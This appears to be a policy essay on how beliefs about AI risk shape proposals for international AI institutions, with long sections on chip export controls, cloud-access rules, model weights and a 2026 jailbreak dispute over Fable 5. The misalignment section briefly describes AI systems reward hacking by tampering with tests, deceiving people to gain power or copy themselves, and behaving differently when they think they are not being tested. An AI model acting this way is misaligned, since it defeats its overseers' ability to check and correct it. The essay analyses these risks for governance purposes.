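# How beliefs about AI risk change which international institutions are needed

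## Threat models, institutional functions, and how one points to the other

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and organisations through which states, companies and others try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Parts of it already exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes principles for AI, and ISO and IEC write technical standards for it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips and the machines that make them. Researchers, officials and company heads have also proposed dozens of new organisations, usually modelled on existing ones: an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), or a shared laboratory like CERN, the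 particle physics centre near Geneva.

These organisations do very different work, and people who propose different ones often have different dangers in mind. A threat model describes how AI causes harm, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and where somebody could stop it. An institutional function is a job that an international body could do, such as setting standards, monitoring compliance or funding research. Inferring a function from a threat model takes several steps, and two people who fear the same thing can still disagree about one of them.

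### Four threat models

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. Worry about misuse is largely worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI techniques to find 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in a few hours. Some were known poisons, including the nerve agent VX, and many of the others were predicted to be orders of magnitude more toxic than VX. Someone would still have to make a compound before it could be used as a weapon, but even a small company could do this part of the work quickly.

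Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can happen without anyone being malicious. Suppose a company trains a coding system by rewarding it each time its program passes a set of tests. The system may learn to tamper with the tests, because tampering earns the reward too. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is mostly a nuisance in a coding tool, but the fear is about far more capable systems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of risks listed in earlier publications, includes misaligned systems that deceive or manipulate people to gain power or to spread copies of themselves. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

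Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to cut safety in order not to fall behind. For example, a government might consider requiring several months of testing for new models, but its industry ministry objects that a rival state will impose no such delay. The rival's industry ministry makes the same objection, and neither country adopts the rule, though both might have preferred that both adopt it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares this with nuclear technology in the twentieth century, when the large rewards for being ahead gave states a reason to overlook safety.

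Present harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, fraud and exclusion from AI's benefits. Exclusion is the easiest to count. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and Africa and South America have almost none. A few places collect most of the economic gains. Because exclusion is partly a failure to receive benefits, institutions designed to prevent harmful events are not well suited to addressing it.

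Most people who write about AI risk hold several of these threat models at once. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions misuse, uneven effects on different groups and racing within a few sentences, and ITU describes AI as many interacting problems. But few people hold all of them. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 kinds. The average framework covered 8 kinds, with a range of 1 to 20.

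The threat models also overlap. A system that can help design weapons could cause mass harm because a malicious person directs it, because its own aims have gone wrong, or because it simply fails. Racing does most of its damage by making other harms more likely, as when a developer in a hurry releases a system that a slower one would have held back. So when two people disagree about institutions, they often disagree about which danger to reduce first, and only sometimes about whether a danger exists.

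People who hold several threat models tend to propose several institutions. In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman call for at least three overlapping regimes, including one to establish facts and advise governments on risk and another to prevent an arms race between states. Agreement on a single regime looks harder. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) says that global coordination with uniform standards and binding enforcement would require convergence on shared threat models, and considers this unrealistic while states mistrust each other. It instead proposes compatible procedures that willing states adopt first and connect later. These would let states with different fears work alongside each other, but would not settle which fears take priority when money or political attention is limited.

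### Eight functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), by eleven researchers at AI companies and universities, divides the possible work of international bodies into eight functions. In its list, "frontier AI" means the most capable systems of the day.

- Conduct or support AI safety research: study dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, and develop ways to reduce both.
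- Build consensus on opportunities and risks: help states reach a common understanding of what AI can do and what to do about it.
- Develop frontier AI: build cutting-edge systems.
- Distribute and enable access: get such systems to people who lack them, and help with the education, infrastructure and local businesses that make them useful.
- Set safety norms and standards: write guidelines for how developers build and release AI and how states regulate it.
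- Support implementation of standards: help states and companies to apply those guidelines.
- Monitor compliance: carry out audits and evaluations, and issue certificates or licences.
- Control inputs: manage or watch the models, computing power and data that go into dangerous systems.

Ho and colleagues then set the functions against four objectives. In simplified form, with "Yes" where they think a function serves the objective, their table looks like this:

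| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Developing frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distributing access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Setting standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
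| Supporting implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Controlling inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

In the last two rows, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a Yes only for geopolitical risk, and a Maybe for safe development and use. Yet people who fear misuse commonly call for control of inputs, and people who fear misalignment commonly call for someone to check what developers are doing. So in 2023, researchers who took both dangers seriously already disputed the usual pairing of risks with functions.

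They reserve input controls for the longer term, when progress in hardware and algorithms could put seriously harmful systems within reach of many actors. They warn that such controls have significant drawbacks because the same chips and models also have harmless uses. On monitoring, they argue that rivalry may make states reluctant to regulate their own industries, so states may eventually need agreements and someone to check compliance. Monitoring gets a Yes in the geopolitical column even though they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. They see better prospects in smaller rivalries.

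The table gives safety research no Yes in any column, though many people who fear misalignment favour it. Ho and colleagues think an international effort could help if it sped up progress or spread the results more widely. They also worry that an outside project would struggle to get access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where those models are. The table groups accidents and misuse together under safe development and use, so a reader who fears only misalignment cannot tell whether a Maybe reflects doubts about misalignment, misuse, or both.

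The paper groups the functions into four possible bodies: a Commission on Frontier AI for scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization for standards and perhaps monitoring, a Frontier AI Collaborative to build and share systems, and an AI Safety Project for research. Other groupings are possible. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models:

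- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

Emergency response has no counterpart among the eight functions of Ho and colleagues, which nearly all concern what to do before something goes wrong.

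Maas and Villalobos also point out that creating new organisations is only one option. A state can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, and states can apply existing international law to AI or adapt existing bodies. Through the chip restrictions, for example, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands control an input to AI without an international organisation.

### Five questions between a danger and a function

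Ho and colleagues explain in a sentence or two which institutional functions each risk calls for. The full inference involves five questions: who causes the harm, where somebody could stop it, whose cooperation that takes, what they would have to know, and how much time they have.

How much rules can reduce a risk depends on its cause. In the database compiled by Slattery and colleagues, earlier publications attribute 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions, with the rest mixed or unclear. Penalties can deter people and companies from acts such as fraud, but they can't deter a model whose training went wrong. Rules against misalignment therefore have to bind the developer, and they help only if the developer knows how to do better.

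Most harms can be addressed at several stages: the sale of chips, training, testing, release, use, and the aftermath. In the case of the toxic molecules, a state could keep the software from unvetted users, watch orders for the ingredients, or leave the tools alone and pursue poisoners. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches AI misuse with cross-border law enforcement, meaning joint investigations and shared evidence, with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent. Someone who fears misuse above all can therefore have little interest in supplier controls, the rules by which the few makers of a key input decide who may have it. But once a developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, anyone can run or alter it, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or refuse a customer. Someone who worries about such models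 will therefore look for ways to intervene before release.

Where a scheme intervenes largely determines whose cooperation it needs. A handful of governments can restrict the machines that make advanced chips, because few countries make those machines. Policing the use of AI requires competent police wherever the users are. A limit on the largest training runs needs the cooperation of every state that could carry out such a run, including those that trust each other least.

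Institutions also need the technical knowledge to carry out their functions. An inspector enforcing a cap on training runs needs to know how much computing power a run used, which can be measured. Certifying that a model has no hidden aims requires a test that reveals them, and researchers still have to find one. Where states still dispute the basic facts, consensus-building may have to come before any of the stricter functions.

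How soon someone expects dangerous AI can change all these answers. One objection to the popular idea of an IPCC for AI, reported by Maas and Villalobos, is that the IPCC itself came after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment. Somebody who expects dangerous systems within five years cannot wait that long, and may prefer an informal club of a few states to a better body that arrives late. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that imperfect mechanisms now are better than perfect ones later, particularly where institutions have to learn by doing. This argument is weaker for measures that states would find hard to undo.

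Two people may agree on the first three answers and still want different things. Suppose both fear misalignment, think developers should stop it before release, and think the leading AI states have to cooperate. One expects researchers to have reliable tests in a few years, so she asks for shared research and evaluation (testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour). The other believes reliable tests may take decades, so he asks for a halt (an agreed stop to development beyond a set level).

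### Bostrom: policing for small actors, governance for large ones

Writers on other dangers made similar inferences before the current proposals for AI. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what happens if one of them is black, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. According to the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

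That condition has three features: states have limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has limited capacity for global governance, and people's motives vary enough that a few would do terrible things if they could. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another forum summary, reproduces Bostrom's demanding definitions of devastation and adequate preventive policing. Devastation means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Adequate preventive policing means real-time surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to carry out an illegal act that nearly everyone condemns.

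Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could be fatal, and the economist Robin Hanson quotes the main examples in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In "safe first strike", powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power, as when a nuclear attack could disarm the enemy. In a worse version of global warming, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe. Finally, a technology may carry a danger that its inventors miss, as would have been the case if the first nuclear test had set the atmosphere alight.

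Which institutions are needed depends on who could cause the harm. States need preventive policing to stop small groups. They need global governance that can hold everyone to an agreement when the threat comes from powerful states, or from many actors who each gain from a slightly harmful act. Misuse of AI by small groups corresponds to Bostrom's "easy nukes", and a race between states resembles his "safe first strike". Neither remedy works as well against a hidden danger, because police and treaties can address only a danger that somebody has noticed. Misalignment is partly a hidden danger, since the developer means no harm and may not see it coming. It calls first for research, evaluation and consensus-building, which Bostrom's two remedies do not single out.

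Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument in Aeon, leaves the question open. The scheme is most useful for showing how far the logic of misuse could go. If anyone with a laptop could cause a catastrophe, and nobody could intervene earlier, only surveillance of everyone could prevent one. People who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to favour intervening at the suppliers while there are few of them.

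### Barrett: whose effort counts

The economist Scott Barrett starts from cooperation instead of destruction. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods, which are benefits that reach people in every country and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for another. A stable climate is an example. States have a standing temptation to let others pay for such goods, but the temptation differs from good to good. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces Barrett's classification, which in shortened form runs as follows:

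| Type | Supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement hard? | Usual instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort of one state or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally | International organisations, some treaties |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, in most cases | Consensus or Security Council resolutions, customary law |
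| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Limiting climate change | Yes | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for time or for oil tankers | No, once enough states take part | Non-binding resolutions, some treaties |

In the first three types, supply depends on countries' efforts in different ways. It equals the largest effort for a single best effort, the smallest for a weakest link, and the sum for an aggregate effort. If three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1, supply is therefore 9, 1 or 19, respectively. If one of the leading countries then raises its effort to 10, supply rises to 10 for a single best effort and 20 for an aggregate effort. It stays at 1 for a weakest link, where money helps only if it is spent on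 the country making the smallest effort.

Grace treats AI races as a problem that calls for mutual restraint. She imagines governments, rather than companies, in charge of building superhuman AI. She argues that each would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for itself, and from racing out of fear that another government would seize them. She compares this restraint to the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which grew partly out of a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean. Restraint costs little money but is hard to enforce, so people who fear races talk a lot about verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement.

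How much verification can achieve depends on states' incentives. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes safety investment among rivals as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so knowing that its rival has complied gives a state no reason to comply itself, and the agreement also needs rewards or penalties. If each state would hold back provided the other did, the only problem is assurance, and good verification might solve it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer addressed both problems, according to Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book. Once a quorum had joined, the treaty imposed trade sanctions on states that stayed out or broke the rules, which removed the advantage of free riding and reassured members.

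Grace is more optimistic about misalignment. Taken in isolation, the technical problem of making AI safe is a single best effort problem, like asteroid defence, because one country might find it worth solving alone and everybody could use the solution. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about breakthroughs in robustness and in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). Grace adds that this holds only if no race is under way, which is a demanding condition.

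Barrett's definitions allow two more pessimistic readings, which are inferences from the scheme and not Grace's own. If every developer has to apply the safety method and one careless developer can cause a disaster, misalignment becomes a weakest link problem once the research is done. If no method arrives in time, safety depends on nobody building the dangerous system, and the good becomes mutual restraint. The same fear of misalignment can lead to a laboratory, a global inspectorate or a halt, depending on one's beliefs about how hard the problem is and how many developers there are.

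Classifying misuse as a weakest-link problem is also an inference, but it has support. Barrett lists securing nuclear materials under that heading, and Blomquist and colleagues use it to argue for basic safety and monitoring capabilities wherever people develop or deploy AI. One lax supplier may be enough for a determined attacker. The problem is easier to manage if only a few suppliers exist, because raising the lowest of three efforts is easier than raising the lowest of 190.

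Present harms fit Barrett's classification of public goods worst. Common technical standards, such as those for testing whether a system treats groups unequally, look like a coordination good, though this is also an inference from Barrett's definitions. Access to computing power is not a public good, because a chip's owner can exclude others and two users cannot both run it at full capacity at once. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the concept to cover human rights, where people disagree about whether a given practice is a violation, and the criticism would apply to much of the discrimination that AI systems produce. Blomquist and colleagues report a deeper objection, which would make the whole classification irrelevant to anyone who accepts it, that talk of public goods reduces injustice to a market failure and draws attention away from unequal power.

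Even when a problem fits a type, the type doesn't determine whether a treaty will succeed. Anomaly notes that the ozone and climate treaties both dealt with aggregate efforts, but the ozone treaty succeeded while the Kyoto Protocol on climate failed. Barrett attributes the difference to the design of the treaties. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whereas clean energy at the time was expensive, and that firms with much to lose lobbied against Kyoto.

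### Whether a problem needs international action at all

A danger can be grave and still be a matter for national law. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer four tests, each a reason why states might prefer to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same four:

- Cross-border externalities: harm lands in a country other than the one where the developer built the system.
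- Regulatory arbitrage: firms move to avoid stricter rules.
- Uneven governance capacity: some states lack the means to regulate well.
- Interoperability: incompatible national standards split markets or make safety measures less effective.

Dennis and colleagues applied the tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of the companies that provide computing power, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a partner institute, recommends leaving those four to national governments or lighter forms of cooperation.

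The results do not align with any single threat model. Someone who fears misuse will like the verdict on computing providers but may be surprised by the one on chips, since chip sales are an obvious place to control supply. For people concerned with present harms, the results leave bias mitigation to national regulators. They can reply that, under the test of uneven capacity, a country without a working regulator cannot take on this work and so has a claim to capacity-building, which is help in acquiring the skills, infrastructure and institutions it needs.

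None of the four tests measures how bad the harm would be, so a minor nuisance that crosses borders passes, while a serious injustice within one country may not. The tests are better at ruling out unnecessary institutions than at ranking the rest. Ruling them out is useful because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when countries act together, they lose some sovereignty, regulators experiment less, and negotiations among countries with different values drag on. Blomquist and colleagues warn that people can waste time either by pressing individual companies to fix a problem that only states can solve together or by negotiating a treaty about something companies could do on their own.

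### What a monitor would watch

"Monitor compliance" is one entry in the list of functions, yet each of the four threat models gives it a different object.

Someone who fears misuse would have the monitor watch who buys chips. *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, explains that chips suit this kind of monitoring because large-scale computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms supply it. An international chip registry would record where the hardware goes, and ITU also mentions tracking who has access to the most capable machines. The monitor needs sales records and customers' names, which it gets from companies that mostly don't want to supply terrorists.

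People who fear misalignment want somebody to monitor how the model itself behaves in tests, and whether it behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is testing it. Chip sales records don't help with this, because a respectable company with properly registered chips can train a deceptive system by accident. The monitor needs access to the model, ideally before release, and staff who can interpret the results.

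If the fear is a race, the monitor checks how large a rival's training runs are and whether they match what the rival has declared. The registry is useful here too, as are reports of the computing power each run used. But the monitored party is now a state, which may have strong reasons to hide something and will suspect the inspectors of spying. One option the Leverhulme Centre lists is privacy-preserving workload monitoring, which would let an inspector learn about a computation without seeing all of it.

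Present harms show up in systems already in use, such as when a bank's system refuses a loan or a police camera misidentifies a face. ITU notes that most computing power goes into running models for daily users, and a body that monitors only large training runs would miss these decisions. It would need complaints, court cases and data on how outcomes differ between groups, which a national regulator is usually better placed to collect than an international body.

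Four delegates could therefore all vote for "international monitoring" and each mean something different. The chip registry would serve two of them, the one who fears misuse and the one who fears a race. But a treaty creating the registry would not give anyone the right to test a model or to ask a bank why it refused a loan.

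## Misuse and proliferation: controls on suppliers and monitoring of customers

People whose greatest fear is misuse tend to look first at the few companies that supply the inputs to AI. If one malicious group with a capable model could cause mass harm, prevention is a weakest-link problem, because the group needs only one lax supplier. If each of *n* suppliers independently has a 1 per cent chance of supplying the group, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for three suppliers and 87 per cent for 200.

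Controlling suppliers is easier than looking for the group among users, as long as there are few suppliers, the group can't do without what they sell, and they can tell a dangerous customer from a harmless one. A service might have 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If its monitor caught nearly every attacker but wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand, investigators would receive about 100,000 false alarms along with at most ten real ones. A company that sells advanced chips by the thousand, by contrast, has few enough large customers to visit them.

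Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a nonproliferation policy on this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would deter rival great powers, but they consider "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) too unpredictable to deter, so they want to limit what such actors can do. The policy has three parts. Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft and leaks. AI security means putting safeguards on the models that people use.

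They don't expect any of these layers to be enough by itself. Three independent layers that each stopped 80 per cent of attempts would together let through 0.8 per cent of them. In practice the layers are not independent, because a group that obtains the weights no longer has to get past the developer's safeguards.

### Chip-making equipment and chips

Controls on suppliers start with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and a few American and Japanese companies make most of the other specialised equipment. The Dutch, American and Japanese governments check where a machine is going and refuse licences for certain countries and factories. The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security,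 which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, extended that claim in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

These checks fail when buyers stockpile machines before a rule takes effect, or make advanced chips with older ones. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced an advanced phone processor for Huawei without the newest lithography machines. Terrorist groups are not going to build chip factories, so for someone worried about small groups, equipment controls matter mostly because they keep the number of chip suppliers low.

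Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. An exporter that needs a licence has to tell the government what it is selling and to whom. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient had to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Only the screening has much to do with misuse, because the cap mainly protects American buyers' supply.

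A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. BIS chose the five countries because it thinks chips sold there are likely to end up elsewhere. The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

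Chips can be diverted from the location on their licence because nobody checks where they are. Hendrycks and colleagues would pay for more inspectors, put tamper-evident cameras in data centres, and supervise the scrapping of old chips to prevent their resale. They would also have chips report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach them from known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a landmark's signal within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the landmark. This is usually accurate enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could then disable itself. Hendrycks and colleagues present such features as a supplement to export controls, since a determined smuggler may defeat the features.

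### Cloud computing

A customer who can't buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud company or a data centre operator. For years it was unclear whether export law covered such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could then apparently rent time on them abroad, and that several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to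 AI chips* (2026).

BIS issued the November rule to close this gap. It says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the figure.

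An exporter selling chips to a data centre has to check the data centre's own customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre screens those customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before selling. A data centre operator who later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold needs permission too, even if the chips have been in place for years. The obvious ways to evade these checks are to hide ownership behind shell companies and to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators.

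The threshold works much better for detecting a company training a large model than for detecting a terrorist group. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. But Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that using a model takes far less computing power than building one. A group that already had the weights could stay well below 750 chips, and if it had no link to an embargoed country, the rule would not cover it however many chips it had.

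Some critics object that AI is too general-purpose for supplier lists, because nearly everyone who wants the inputs has an innocent use for them. The November rule already exempts one such use, commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Enforcing that exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing, because an operator can switch from recommending videos to training a model without moving any hardware.

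Regulators of chemicals face a milder form of the same problem. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes but also mustard gas, so governments license its export according to the buyer and the intended use. Governments can still put a product with many ordinary uses on a control list, but they then have to rely mostly on customer checks to prevent misuse. Officials can check the buyers of large clusters, but not everyone who rents a few chips for an afternoon.

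### Model weights

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer is the original supplier, whether it sells the weights, publishes them or loses them to a thief. In January 2025 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to export certain weights, under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The requirement covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration declined to enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed its export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster reports. Protecting weights is now mostly up to developers.

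Even in its original form, the control did not cover open-weight models. For someone who fears misuse, this is the larger gap, because nobody can take back a published model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, publishing its weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. They propose an international agreement against publishing models above set levels of capability, such as the skills of an expert virologist.

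Their standard for security against theft is more modest. They want developers to be able to resist well-funded terrorists and employees who leak weights on principle, but not the most capable states. Keeping those states out could take years, and American companies would have to remove many of the Chinese researchers they depend on. Under any standard, theft of weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium, which leaves the stock short. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft.

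### Access to the model

Most users send requests to a model on computers that the developer controls and never have the weights themselves, so the developer can identify customers, block requests and close accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues would reserve sensitive capabilities for verified customers, such as virologists with a legitimate need. They also want governments to test the safeguards, and suggest presuming developers partly liable when somebody uses their systems to cause major harm. They prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

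In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026). Mythos 5, which has some of the limits removed, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Such safeguards fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets past them. Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of the model's abilities in cyberattacks. The company thinks somebody will probably find one eventually, and suspects that no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks altogether.

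On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, and on 30 June it revoked the whole order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records. Anthropic had by then agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

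Supplier control worked very quickly here, because one letter to one company took away a product with hundreds of millions of users. But nationality is a poor guide to whether a user is malicious. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, while requiring a licence for the security staff of a Canadian hospital. Its legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that three earlier BIS opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and that a customer with employees in Canada sued.

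It is also unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Mayer Brown cites public reporting that it gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back, described the jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had turned up minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The objection about general-purpose technology is strongest here, because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws, and the developer may have only the customer's identity to tell them apart.

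Access to the most cyber-capable models now depends largely on arrangements between companies and the government. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the partial exemption, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process.

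### Three precedents

People who propose supplier controls for AI often point to weapons and finance. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor it had received for peaceful purposes. The group's members, fewer than fifty governments, agree on lists of nuclear goods and other goods with nuclear uses, and each member applies the lists through its own export licences. A country that wants the main nuclear items usually has to accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities. The group has no inspectors, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

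The Australia Group works in a similar way for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used imported materials to make chemical weapons during its war with Iran. Members keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Without this practice, a buyer could go from one supplier to the next.

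The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes standards for national laws rather than controlling goods. These standards include requiring banks to know who their customers are. Experts from other countries review whether a state has the right laws and whether they work in practice. States with serious weaknesses go on a public list, and banks elsewhere examine their transactions more closely. The threat of slower and more expensive banking gives governments a reason to fix them.

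Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. They may be right, though it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making the weapons. The controls have also had serious failures. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies inside Japan, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Export controls could do little about purchases that never crossed a border, and a group that rents chips from a company in its own country would also avoid them easily.

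Supplier clubs also face complaints about legitimacy because the suppliers write rules that excluded states have to live with. Developing countries have long argued that such controls hold back peaceful technology. Many also noticed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception in 2008 for India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new chip rule is open to a similar complaint. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department imposed it without prior notice and comment. Companies in the five newly restricted countries need licences that qualifying American companies there don't.

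One answer is that mass-casualty terrorism threatens the excluded states too. Hendrycks and colleagues even hope that China will guard its own chips if the United States treats chips like fissile material, because neither country gains when terrorists obtain them. But current US policy makes this harder because it tries to keep chips from Chinese companies. A club can also do without outsiders' consent only while they have no other supplier and the club doesn't need their help. It already needs help from countries such as Malaysia, whose regulators are much better placed than officials in Washington to see what a Malaysian data centre is doing. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. So an unfair regime may also be a less effective one.

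### Certifying states

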